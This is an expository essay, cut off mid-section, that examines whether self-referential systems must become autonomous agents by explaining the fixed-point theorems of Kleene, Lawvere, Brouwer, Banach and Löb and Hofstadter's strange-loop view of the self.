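# Do Self-Referential Systems Necessarily Become Autonomous Agents? The Fixed-Point Arguments and Their Gaps

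## The claim and the steps it needs

A system is self-referential if it contains or constructs a description of itself. Sentences can refer to themselves, computer programs can inspect their own code, and people think about their own thinking. Some authors hold that a system that models itself richly enough, and can change itself, must come to have goals and make its own choices, and so become an autonomous agent. An agent here is a system whose actions depend on their expected results and on a ranking of those results. It is autonomous if its goals are in some sense its own and did not simply come from a designer.

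Supporters of the claim often appeal to fixed-point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, an x such that f(x) = x. Squaring, for instance, has fixed points at 0 and 1. These theorems prove that certain self-referring objects exist, such as sentences about their own provability and programs that compute with their own code. Whether the existence of these objects implies anything about goals or choices is a separate question.

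The ideas come from several fields. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and in 1936 Stephen Kleene extended self-reference from sentences to machines. George Kampis, in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, credits a circle of cyberneticians including Ross Ashby, Heinz von Foerster and Humberto Maturana with first asking what self-reference means for the mind. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought the subject to a large readership in 1979 with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. AI researchers have since encountered it in designing machines that must reason about a world that contains them. No single text makes the whole argument from self-reference to autonomy, so the five-step version below is a reconstruction, and an author who accepts one step may well reject the next.

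### Self-reference, self-models and self-modification

Self-reference asks very little of a system. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself, and nothing in it predicts or changes anything.

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own structure or behaviour that it can use for prediction. In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case cites experiments from 2006 in which robots with self-models compensated for injuries that impaired their movement. He also distinguishes low-level self-models, such as a machine's complete wiring diagram, from higher-level ones, which describe how the system generally tends to behave. His human example of a higher-level self-model is "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time."

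Self-modification is a system's changing the rules or code by which it will later operate. It can occur without self-modeling, as when an installer overwrites its own program file with no model of what it overwrites, and a robot with fixed code can model its own legs without modifying itself. Kampis argues that a program can never modify itself completely. A LISP program can rewrite its own text as it runs, but the interpreter that translates the text into machine code stays the same. If a programmer makes the interpreter rewritable too, some lower level still stays fixed, ultimately the processor chip. A passage in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes* makes a related point about people, who change their own mental rules and the rules for changing those rules, but only, so to speak, as software. A system that can change itself therefore always changes some parts by means of others that stay fixed,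 and whether its goals are in the changeable parts or the fixed ones matters to the argument.

A definition can also assume the conclusion. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) defines a self-model as the internal structure by which an agent distinguishes itself from its environment, predicts the effects of its actions and maintains one identity as external conditions change. On that definition, anything with a self-model is already an agent, so there is nothing left to prove. The thinner definition, on which a self-model is a self-representation usable for prediction, leaves the question open.

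### The argument in five steps

1. A system that represents its world richly enough comes to represent itself, since it is part of that world.
2. A complete model of the system must include the model itself. This threatens an endless regress, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees a self-description that closes the loop, and so supplies a stable self-model.
3. To have such a self-model is to be self-aware.
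4. A self-aware system that can change itself has many possible successors. To settle on one it must rank them, and a system with such a ranking has preferences.
5. The system acts on its preferences. It therefore chooses, and is an autonomous agent.

Hofstadter accepts the first step, self-representation. According to Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, he holds that a brain contains symbols for things, places and friends, and naturally one for its owner. Physics Today's review, *I Am a Strange Loop*, adds his reason for singling out humans: their representational system is universal, in that the brain can simulate any pattern. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, argues differently for self-representation. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and never has to think about himself, with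 Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Emmy can think about herself because she is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings. This is weaker than what the reconstruction needs, because a system might be able to represent itself and never do so.

Case argues that if a machine M contained a complete model of itself, that model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on without end, so M would be infinite and therefore not a machine. He avoids this regress by putting the copy outside the machine. In his example, a robot with a transparent front reads its own mechanism in a mirror, copies it onto a board, and can then run any computation on the copy. Kleene's recursion theorem is the exact version of this idea. The robot gains complete knowledge of its own mechanism, which is much less than knowing what its actions will lead to. Emmy is smaller than her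 environment, so she cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of all of it.

One family of theories of consciousness identifies self-modelling with awareness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes this as one stance among several, in which a system becomes conscious when it can represent its own mental states, so that it both processes sensory input and represents that it is doing so. Case accepts the first two steps for suitable machines and goes no further. He offers his robot as an idealisation of the self-modelling component of human consciousness, and explicitly leaves out awareness and qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

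The step to preferences is harder to attribute to a source. *Embedded Agency* describes the right situation, since Emmy can improve herself and has to worry about altering her original goals in undesirable ways, but it assumes that she already has those goals. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) applies fixed-point reasoning to AI systems that revise their goals in a controlled way. It finds that a system pursuing moderated goal evolution appears to need a predictive model of how variants of itself would perform. That would mean that pursuing a certain kind of goal requires self-modelling, whereas the reconstruction needs self-modelling to lead to goals.

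The sources disagree about the last step. Hofstadter's loop includes decisions from the outset. A person acts, takes in the world's response, and then "the updated 'you' makes more decisions". Closer to Truth's *Hofstadter's Strange Loops* reports that he derives both free will and the self from the same source. *How to avoid ethically relevant Machine Consciousness* (2016) holds that a self-model can arise without anyone building it in, and that it "simply crystallizes out" as a system discovers its own workings. But the paper also says that the system comes to model a false relationship, in which self-models cause its activities. *Embedded Agency* leaves the matter unresolved. Emmy's action is one more fact about her environment, and because she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to "choose" it over the rest.

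### What "necessarily" can mean

The claim that self-referential systems necessarily become agents might mean that agency follows from self-reference by logic alone. The claim then covers every self-referential system, so a single counterexample refutes it. Case proves the existence of a candidate, a program e that outputs 1 if its input is e's own code and 0 otherwise. The program has perfect access to its own description and uses it, but it has no goal, unless producing the correct output counts as one. In that case every program has a goal, whether or not it refers to itself. Case's University of Delaware page, *Machine Self-Reference*, describes the use that the robot with the mirror makes of its self-knowledge as "whatever was built into it". A defender of logical necessity therefore needs premises beyond self-reference.

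A more modest version restricts the claim to systems above some level of complexity. Susan Blackmore (2007), in *Review of I Am a Strange Loop*, attributes this version to Hofstadter: a self "automatically arises" in a machine with a sufficiently sophisticated repertoire of categories. Notes on *Gödel, Escher, Bach* from Loyola Marymount University are slightly less definite, describing such patterns as "emergent, if not inevitable". Stephen Cass, reviewing Hofstadter's later book, describes self-awareness as a matter of degree. A mosquito probably has none, a dog has some, and not every brain or computer can support the full human kind. Case's little program doesn't count against this version, since it presumably falls far below the threshold. But it is hard to say where the threshold lies. If it is defined as the point at which selves appear, the claim is true by definition and predicts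 nothing.

The third possibility is that self-models and agency arise only under training or selection, in systems where they are useful. In computability theory, self-reference permits very short programs and sometimes wins games, and Case suggests that human self-reflection may have evolved because compact brains and success in survival games were advantageous. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) examines the conditions under which self-models arise in a small recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. The study measures "agency gain", the improvement in prediction from knowing one's own action. Explicit self-representation appeared late in an ordered sequence, after stable perception and an implicit attribution of causes, and the network sustained it only when it was causally useful. The study leaves open whether the same constraints hold for other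 architectures. Agency gain measures prediction, so a positive value does not show that the network has preferences.

These readings matter because the argument's conclusion can be no more necessary than its weakest step. Even if a theorem proves that a self-description exists, systems may build and keep self-models only when training rewards them. In that case, the conclusion holds at best for systems trained that way.

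### Grades of agency

"Agent", like "necessarily", has stronger and weaker senses. The weakest covers feedback control. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off, without estimating the effect. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) describes a reflex agent as a system that performs a preset action when a certain event occurs and a certain condition holds, and a thermostat fits this description. It hardly qualifies as an agent under the definition of agency given earlier, although engineers often use the word for such devices.

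A chess program pursues a goal. It generates possible moves, predicts the positions they lead to, scores those positions with an evaluation function (the rule a system uses to score outcomes or candidate changes to itself) and plays the move with the best score. Unlike the thermostat's behaviour, the program's depends on expected results. But its goal comes from the programmer. If someone reversed the sign of the evaluation function, the program would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

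A system has stable preferences if it consistently ranks the many kinds of outcome it meets and keeps that ranking from one occasion to the next. Srinivasa and Deshmukh give the standard formal version from rational choice theory. Each option is a set of outcomes with probabilities attached, and the agent prefers option M to option L exactly when E(u(L)) < E(u(M)), where u assigns a number to each outcome and E takes the average weighted by probability. A chess program ranks chess positions consistently, since its function never changes, but it ranks nothing else. It has no ranking of a won game against being switched off, whereas a person ranks a game of chess against sleep, work and the company of friends, in broadly the same way from week to week.

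A person can also ask whether winning at chess is worth caring about, and give it up. Choosing one's own goals by reflection is close to what *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) calls self-governance, which is acting by rules one has made oneself. The paper distinguishes self-governance from three less demanding kinds of autonomy. A self-driving laboratory has one kind, because it runs experiments without human feedback. A single-celled organism has another, because it regulates itself, though in ways its species fixes. The third is authenticity, which a system has when it acts from what it has experienced and learned as an individual. The paper requires authenticity for agency, so a cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables counts as an agent. A Mars rover does not, because it was never up to the rover whether to explore. Agency in this sense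 does not require self-governance, since the cat has not reflected on its goals.

Adding a self-model does not automatically move a system up these grades. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a record of how slowly its heater responds, and it now switches the heater off early to avoid overheating the room. The thermostat has a self-model and uses it to predict. Perhaps it has moved closer to pursuing a goal, since its switching now depends on a forecast, but the householder still chooses the set point. The last step of the reconstruction has the same ambiguity. "It chooses" is true of a chess program if choosing means playing the highest-scoring move. But to be autonomous, a system needs at least stable preferences that no designer merely handed to it, and on the boldest versions of the claim it also needs the power to reflect on its goals and replace them.

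### Where the views part

There are four views on this question. Hofstadter holds that a sufficiently rich loop of self-reference is already a self, and that choice comes with it. A second view, from decision theory, treats agency as choice among self-fulfilling beliefs, which are true because the system holds them. For example, if an arm moves whenever the system believes it will, the system can move the arm by settling on that belief. A third view, common in work on self-modifying AI, is that self-modification creates no goals but tends to make existing ones stable, because a system that judges changes to itself by its present goals has reason to avoid changes that would defeat them. The fourth is that agency needs something self-reference does not supply, possibly consciousness or a living body that regulates itself. The disagreements are mainly about three steps in the reconstructed argument: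 from having a self-model to being self-aware, from being self-aware to having preferences, and from having a self-model to that model affecting what the system does.

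## What the fixed-point theorems guarantee

The argument from self-reference to autonomy relies on a fixed-point theorem to supply a stable self-model. Five theorems are relevant, named after Stephen Kleene, William Lawvere, L. E. J. Brouwer, Stefan Banach and Martin Löb. They apply to different kinds of object, such as programs, sentences and points in space, and their conclusions differ in strength. Most establish only that a fixed point exists. Banach's theorem also shows that there is exactly one and that applying the function repeatedly leads to it.

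### Quines

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without opening the file that contains it. This one, in the language Python, has two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program as data, with a gap (%r) where the template itself belongs. The second line is an instruction that fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. Inside the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign, so the output matches the source character for character.

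The quine avoids the regress that worried Case because its template describes everything except itself. The instruction then uses the template twice, as the pattern to fill and as the material that fills it. Unlike Case's robot, a quine needs no outside copy of itself, because it can rebuild its full text at any time.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds the same division in the self-reproducing automaton that the mathematician John von Neumann began to design in the late 1940s. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint. The constructor uses one to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other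 to that machine.

Printing is only one thing a program can do with its own text. A small change to the quine gives:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This program prints 50, the number of characters in its own source. It has a complete and accurate description of itself, which it uses to count the characters. A programmer could just as easily make it encrypt the description or search it for the letter e. The self-description would be equally good in each case, and the programmer's instruction would determine what the program does with it.

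### Kleene's recursion theorem

Kleene's theorem generalises the quine. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write run(e, z) for the output of program e on input z. Some programs never halt, in which case run(e, z) has no value. Two programs behave alike if, on every input, they either both halt with the same output or both run forever. A function f from numbers to numbers is total computable if some program computes it and halts on every input. Since the numbers stand for programs, such a function is a mechanical procedure for turning any program into another one. The logician Hartley Rogers gave the theorem this form:

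*For every total computable function f there is a program e that behaves like f(e).*

The proof takes four steps.

1. For each number x, let q(x) be the program that does the following on input z: run program x on the number x and, if that halts with output v, run program v on z. In symbols, run(q(x), z) = run(run(x, x), z). Writing this program down is mechanical, even if the result never halts when someone runs it, so q is total computable.
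2. The function that takes x to f(q(x)) is then total computable as well. Let b be a program that computes it, so that run(b, x) = f(q(x)).
3. Give b its own number as input. It halts, and run(b, b) = f(q(b)).
4. Let e = q(b). For every z, run(e, z) = run(run(b, b), z) = run(f(q(b)), z) = run(f(e), z). So e behaves like f(e).

Running b on its own number corresponds to filling the quine's template with a copy of itself. Terwijn (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory*, concedes that the proof has "an air of mystery" and takes up two cryptic lines in Kleene's original paper. He explains that Kleene found the idea in the lambda calculus, a formal notation for functions in which a function can take itself as an argument, and translated it into the theory of computation. The proof is constructive, so a programmer who has f can compute e from it. For example, if f(p) is the program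 that prints the number p whatever its input, then e prints its own number, which is a quine in numerical form.

The program e is a fixed point only in a loose sense, because f(e) and e can be different programs with the same behaviour. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) gives the example f(n) = n + 1. By Kleene's theorem, some program e behaves exactly like program e + 1, even though no number equals its own successor.

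Kleene's version is closer to what people usually mean by self-reference. For every computable function g of two inputs, there is a program e such that run(e, z) = g(e, z) for every input z. In other words, e computes g with its own code as the first input. Case's robot with the mirror illustrates this version. In any ordinary programming language, Kleene's version follows from Rogers's. If f(p) is the program that computes g(p, z) on input z, then any fixed point of f is a program e of the kind Kleene's version requires.

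The two versions are not always equivalent, however. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) describes Kleene's as apparently the more general. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) cites Riccardi's 1980 proof that some unusual ways of numbering the computable functions have fixed points of Rogers's kind but not of Kleene's. Under such a numbering, every mechanical transformation leaves the behaviour of some program unchanged, but programs are not guaranteed in general to be able to use their own code. So even in computability theory, the existence of a fixed point does not ensure a usable self-description.

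The theorem also doesn't require the fixed point to do anything in particular. Suppose f inserts an endless loop at the start of every program. Then f(p) never halts for any p, so the fixed points of f are exactly the programs that never halt. If f instead replaces every program with one that prints 7, its fixed points are the programs that print 7.

Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to a function that simulates a given program for a limited number of steps, which yields a program that simulates itself. They then add an evaluation function, V, that scores the simulated run, and a function, M, that modifies the code in response to the score. The fixed point is now a program that assesses and rewrites itself. But V and M are assumptions of the construction. The theorem would still apply if someone reversed the scores, and the resulting program might then rewrite itself for the worse.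 Zhang and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't show that present language models contain any such mechanism.

The theorem also does not cover every function on programs. Terwijn notes that functions without fixed points exist, but none of them is computable. One such function sends every program that always prints 0 to one that always prints 1, and sends every other program to one that always prints 0. No program behaves like the program it is sent to. To compute this function, a machine would have to decide whether an arbitrary program always prints 0. Higuchi shows that a procedure for deciding this could also be used to determine whether a given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve.

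### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 Lawvere identified the step shared by the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Gödel and others. He worked in category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the result for ordinary sets and functions.

*Let A and B be sets. Suppose g assigns to each element a of A a function g(a) from A to B, and that every function from A to B is g(a) for some a. Then every map t from B to B has a fixed point.*

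To prove it, define a function h from A to B by h(x) = t(g(x)(x)). By hypothesis, h = g(a) for some a. Applying both to a gives

g(a)(a) = h(a) = t(g(a)(a)),

so the element b = g(a)(a) satisfies t(b) = b.

In this argument, each element of A can be an input to a function and also represents a function, much as a program can be both text and something that processes text. The expression g(x)(x) applies the function that x represents to x itself.

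The theorem is most useful in reverse. If some map from B to B has no fixed point, then no g can represent every function from A to B. Let B be {0, 1} and let t be NOT, which exchanges 0 and 1 and so has no fixed point. A function from A to {0, 1} amounts to a yes-or-no property of the elements of A. It follows that the elements of a set can never represent all the yes-or-no properties of those same elements. Suppose A has three elements and g represents these three functions:

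| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(0) | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| g(1) | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| g(2) | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal, in bold, is 0, 1, 0. Applying NOT to each entry gives 1, 0, 1. This function differs from g(0) at 0, from g(1) at 1 and from g(2) at 2, so it is missing from the table. Enlarging A doesn't help, because the larger table has a longer diagonal, which gives a new missing row. The same reasoning, applied to infinite sets, proves Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than elements. Related arguments show that there are limits on what a system can know about itself.

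Read from hypothesis to conclusion, the theorem has almost no content for plain sets. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) observe in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* that any set with more than one element has a map to itself with no fixed point. Higuchi states that the hypothesis holds exactly when A is non-empty and B has a single element. The fixed point is then that element.

Interesting fixed points require a narrower class of functions. Yanofsky points out that the proof needs only one function to be represented, the h built from t, not every function from A to B. He derives Kleene's theorem this way, using an h that programs can represent. Higuchi cautions that the derivation must also handle programs that never halt, which have no counterpart in the version for sets.

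Higuchi builds another example from sets of natural numbers. Each number encodes an instruction of the form "once the input contains these numbers, output that one". Under his coding, 14 means "always output 4", and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} is therefore also a list of instructions, which can be applied to any set of numbers, including itself. Every function that such lists can express has a fixed point. The limitation is that enlarging the input never removes an output. An instruction such as "output 7 unless the input contains 7" would reproduce the contradiction with NOT, but it has no code.

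### Brouwer's theorem and Banach's theorem

NOT has no fixed point on {0, 1}, but its natural extension to the whole interval from 0 to 1 does. The function f(x) = 1 − x still exchanges 0 and 1, and it leaves 1/2 where it is. Brouwer's theorem of 1911 covers this case:

*Every continuous map from a closed ball of finite dimension to itself has a fixed point.*

A closed ball includes its boundary, so in one dimension it is an interval with both endpoints, and in two dimensions it is a disc with its rim. A continuous map has no jumps. In one dimension, the proof takes a continuous map f from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the difference f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. The difference is continuous, so it must equal 0 somewhere in the interval, and at that point f(x) = x.

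If any of the hypotheses fails, there may be no fixed point. Halving has no fixed point on the interval with 0 removed, because 0 is the only number equal to its own half. A quarter turn of a flat ring moves every point of the ring, because the centre of the rotation lies in the hole. If f(x) is 1 for x below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upwards, f has no fixed point, because it jumps from above the line y = x to below it.

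Even when Brouwer's theorem applies, it does not give the number of fixed points or a way to reach them. On the interval from 0 to 1, squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1. Repeated squaring from 0.9 gives roughly 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, and the values keep shrinking towards 0. Because nearby values move towards 0, it is called an attracting fixed point. Nearby values move away from 1, which is called a repelling fixed point, so a system that followed this rule would stay at 1 only if it started at exactly 1. For f(x) = 1 − x, the fixed point 1/2 neither attracts nor repels. A value that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

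Convergence needs a stronger hypothesis, which Banach supplied in 1922. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its points, and it is complete if every sequence whose terms draw arbitrarily close together has a limit in the set. A contraction is a map f for which some constant c below 1 satisfies

distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c × distance(x, y)

for all x and y.

*A contraction on a non-empty complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application of the map converges to it from every starting point.*

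The function f(x) = x/2 + 1 on the real numbers halves all distances and has the fixed point 2. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and from 10 it gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. The distance to 2 halves at each step, so the starting value matters less and less. A single constant c must work for every pair of points. On the numbers from 1 upwards, g(x) = x + 1/x brings any two distinct points closer together, but no single c works for all pairs. It has no fixed point, because 1/x is never zero, and applying it repeatedly gives values that grow without limit.

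Banach's theorem guarantees convergence to a fixed point but doesn't restrict which point that is. Iterating x/2 + 1 converges to 2, while iterating x/2 + 3 converges to 6. In general, x/2 + k converges to 2k, so whoever chooses k also chooses the result. If a system settles on the same state from every starting point, its rule of change is stable. Finding out whether that state is a goal, or anything else of interest, requires looking at what the states represent and where the rule came from.

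### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns self-referential sentences in theories that contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Each sentence in such a theory has a code number, which lets the theory express facts about provability as facts about numbers. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart of Kleene's theorem for these theories. For every property that the theory can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves "G if and only if the code of G has the property". As with programs, the fixed point is loose, because the two sides are different sentences that the theory proves equivalent.

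Applied to the property of not being provable, the lemma gives Gödel's sentence, which the theory does not prove if it is consistent. Applied to provability, the lemma gives a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether H is provable. The equivalence alone doesn't appear to decide the matter, since H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false. Löb answered the question in 1955 with a general theorem:

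*If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", then it proves P.*

"Provable" means provable in Peano arithmetic throughout. For H, the theorem's condition holds by construction, so H is provable and therefore true.

The proof uses a sentence L that the diagonal lemma supplies, equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because the theory proves the two equivalent. It is also provable that L is provable, since anyone can check a finite proof. Combining these, P is provable.
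2. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". By hypothesis it also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together these give "if L is provable, then P".
3. That last statement is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, Peano arithmetic proves that L is provable. With the statement from step 2, it proves P.

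The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is strong, as the false sentence 0 = 1 shows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it also does not prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", although that statement amounts only to the claim that the theory is consistent. Work on self-modifying AI treats this as an obstacle to an AI trusting a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

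Löb's theorem depends on a property of proofs, and its reasoning becomes paradoxical if we replace provability with truth. Yanofsky considers a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C, then A", for an arbitrary A. If we assume C, then "if C, then A" also holds, and so does A. This proves "if C, then A", which is equivalent to C, so C holds and A follows. Since A was arbitrary, allowing such sentences without restriction would let us prove anything. Yanofsky suspects that the problem is unrestricted use of the diagonal lemma.

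Löb's theorem, unlike Kleene's or Brouwer's, settles a substantive question about a class of fixed points by showing that every sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. But it settles only whether these sentences are true. H is about its own provability, so a reader who learns that H is true learns nothing about any other subject.

### Maps with no fixed points and maps with too many

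Without hypotheses like these, fixed points are a matter of chance. Take n points and send each one to a point picked at random from all n, independently of the others. A given point stays where it is with probability 1/n and moves with probability 1 − 1/n, so the probability that all n points move is

(1 − 1/n)^n.

For n = 2, the probability that a random map has no fixed point is 1/4. There are four maps from {0, 1} to itself: the identity, the two constant maps, and NOT. Only NOT has no fixed point. The probability is 8/27, or about 30%, for n = 3 and about 35% for n = 10, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as n grows. This is true even though a random map has one fixed point on average for every n. So the fact that a system's states feed back into its later states does not establish that any state reproduces itself.

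At the opposite extreme, the identity map fixes every point. It satisfies the hypotheses of Kleene's theorem and, on a ball, those of Brouwer's. It preserves distances, so it is not a contraction on any space with more than one point. If a self-modification rule changes nothing, every possible system is a fixed point of that rule, including systems with no self-model and no goals. Calling something a fixed point is therefore informative only if we also describe the function that fixes it.

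Between these extremes, a function may have several fixed points, with no basis for choosing one. Higuchi gives a pair of equations for two truth values, x = (p or y) and y = (q and x). When p is false and q is true, they reduce to x = y and y = x, so both values can be false or both can be true. One can add a rule that selects the solution with the fewest true values, as mathematicians often do when they define functions by recursion, but the equations don't require that rule.

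These differences matter for the claim that a fixed-point theorem gives a system a stable self-model. Kleene's theorem does provide self-description for programs, but it does not show that this description is unique, that a system without one will come to have one, or that a system will return to it after a disturbance. Writing of "the" fixed point of self-modelling assumes uniqueness, and writing that a system settles into it assumes convergence. Of the five theorems, only Banach's provides both, and its hypothesis concerns distances between states and does not involve self-reference.

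| Theorem | What it assumes | Existence | Uniqueness | Convergence | What it leaves open about the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene (Rogers's form) | f is a total computable function on programs, in a standard numbering | Yes, up to behaviour | No | No | What the program does, which depends on f and may be nothing at all |
| Lawvere (for sets) | g maps A onto all functions from A to B | Yes | Yes, but only because B has a single element | No | Nothing for plain sets; for narrower classes of functions, which element it is and what it represents |
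| Brouwer | f is a continuous map from a closed ball of finite dimension to itself | Yes | No | No | Where it lies, how many others there are, and whether it attracts or repels |
| Banach | f is a contraction on a non-empty complete metric space | Yes | Yes | Yes, from every starting point | What the point represents, and why f is the rule |
| Löb | Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P" | The diagonal lemma supplies the self-referential sentence; Löb's theorem shows that P is provable | Sentences equivalent to their own provability are all provable, and so equivalent to one another | Does not apply | Whether the sentence has any subject beyond its own provability |

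## The view that a loop of self-reference is already a self

The fixed-point theorems prove that self-describing objects exist, but not what those objects do. Hofstadter and several cyberneticians argue that when a system's representations or processes loop back on themselves in a rich enough way, a self exists, and it makes sense to talk about what that self decides. Hofstadter took Gödel's proof as his model. The cyberneticians began with circular processes in perception and in living cells, and the mathematician Louis Kauffman later formulated a fixed-point theorem for their idea.

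### Hofstadter's strange loop

Hofstadter's account begins with an animal's need to sort things into categories. An animal that cannot tell food from predators soon dies, so evolution favours brains with what he calls symbols, which are groups of neurons that fire together when the animal perceives or thinks about a certain kind of thing. As Nenu explains in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* (2022), the animal itself is part of every environment it meets, so Hofstadter expects it to develop at least a crude symbol for itself.

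In humans this self-symbol is rudimentary at birth. It grows as a child acts, observes how things and people react, and adds what she learns about herself to it, for example that she is funny or bad at public speaking. Hofstadter describes his own as "coalescing out of an initial void". The mature self-symbol also tracks which other symbols are active. He wrote in 1979 that this requires "symbols for symbols, and symbols for the actions of symbols", and he thought that this monitoring resembled what people call consciousness. Nenu points out that Hofstadter treats thinking, consciousness and having a soul as the same thing. For him, then, the mature self-symbol is the "I", and having one is the same as being someone.

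A strange loop is a series of steps that each seem to lead to a higher level and yet end where they began. In M. C. Escher's print *Drawing Hands*, each of two hands draws the other, so each seems to be both above and below the other. The loop exists only in the picture, because Escher drew both hands from outside it. Hofstadter calls Escher's level the inviolate level, and he thinks brains have one too, where neurons simply fire beneath symbols that can represent one another in a tangle.

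The loop in Gödel's proof involves no such trick. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead designed *Principia Mathematica*, their system for deriving mathematics from logic, to keep self-reference out, but Gödel's code numbers brought it back in. Arithmetic with addition alone cannot encode its own proofs, and a mechanical procedure can decide every sentence in it. Adding multiplication is enough to produce self-referential sentences, whether or not anyone intends them. Hofstadter similarly expects that symbols in a brain, once rich enough to represent the world, will also come to represent that process of representation. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because it explains how a self could appear in a system without anyone putting it there.

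It is less clear how much choice such a self has. Closer to Truth reported that Hofstadter derives free will from the loop, but Nenu describes him as a hard determinist who considers the feeling of being in charge an illusion that people cannot escape.

### What the Gödel analogy adds

Hofstadter uses Gödel's theorem as an analogy for the self, without claiming that it applies to brains, and he warned against carrying results from mathematical logic unchanged into other fields. Nenu finds the analogy weak in several places. The diagonal lemma gives logicians a recipe for constructing a theory's Gödel sentence from its axioms, but nobody has a recipe for constructing a self-symbol from symbols that overlap and are active to varying degrees. A theory also has infinitely many Gödel-like sentences, none of them special, whereas the brain as Hofstadter describes it has one dominant self. And unlike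 a sentence of arithmetic, a self changes with experience and eventually dies.

The missing recipe matters most because the diagonal lemma makes self-reference unavoidable in arithmetic. Without a counterpart for brains, nothing shows that symbols that represent the world must also represent themselves. Nenu calls the claim "a philosophical credo" that nobody can currently confirm or refute, though he finds it fairly plausible.

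Nenu also disputes Hofstadter's interpretation of the mathematics. Hofstadter holds that one can tell from a self-referential formula's meaning alone whether it is provable. Nenu cites results by the logicians Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo, who found three ways of expressing "provable" in arithmetic. A sentence equivalent to the claim that it is provable is itself provable under the first, undecidable under the second and refutable under the third.

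An example shows how the third case can arise. Let P be the property of being a provable sentence other than 0 = 1. If arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so exactly the provable sentences have P. Arithmetic refutes the statement that 0 = 1 has P, because the definition of P excludes 0 = 1. It also refutes 0 = 1 itself, and any two refutable statements are equivalent, so 0 = 1 is equivalent to the statement that it has P. This makes 0 = 1 a fixed point of a property that picks out the provable sentences. Henkin's sentence is also a fixed point of such a property, but it is true, while 0 = 1 is false.

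The best reply, which Nenu anticipates, is that Hofstadter only meant ways of expressing provability that satisfy Löb's conditions, one of which is that the theory can prove that whatever follows from provable sentences is provable. P fails this condition. When all the conditions hold, Löb's theorem applies and the self-referential sentence is provable, as Hofstadter would predict. This reply saves the logical claim but makes the analogy harder to use. To check Löb's conditions, a logician has to know how the formula was constructed, and nobody knows how a brain constructs its self-symbol or what the corresponding conditions would be.

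Hofstadter also uses Gödel to show that some facts make sense only at a high level of description. Nenu makes the same point with a chess position in which nothing refers to itself. Suppose White's dark-squared bishop is on g5, all eight white pawns are still on the board, and the two that block the bishop's way out have never moved. The bishop cannot have left its starting square, and no pawn can have been promoted to a second bishop, so the position cannot occur in a legal game. Trying out moves one by one would be a hopeless way to discover this.

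The analogy shows that a system of meaningless rules can contain statements about itself that nobody planned. But Peano arithmetic has this property too, so if self-encoding were enough, arithmetic would contain infinitely many selves. Hofstadter would presumably exclude it because its sentences, including the ones Gödel constructed, do not perceive anything, learn from experience or guide behaviour. In that case, those abilities make the self-symbol a self.

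### Eigenbehaviours and eigenforms

Von Foerster's version starts from perception. An animal's sensations and movements depend on each other. In *Objects*, a set of lecture slides on von Foerster's paper, Choe (2007) writes this as s = S(m) and m = M(s), where s is a sensation and m a movement. Substituting the second equation into the first gives s = S(M(s)), so a stable sensation is a fixed point of the loop. Von Foerster called the stable pattern an eigenbehaviour and held that what we call objects are "tokens" for such patterns.

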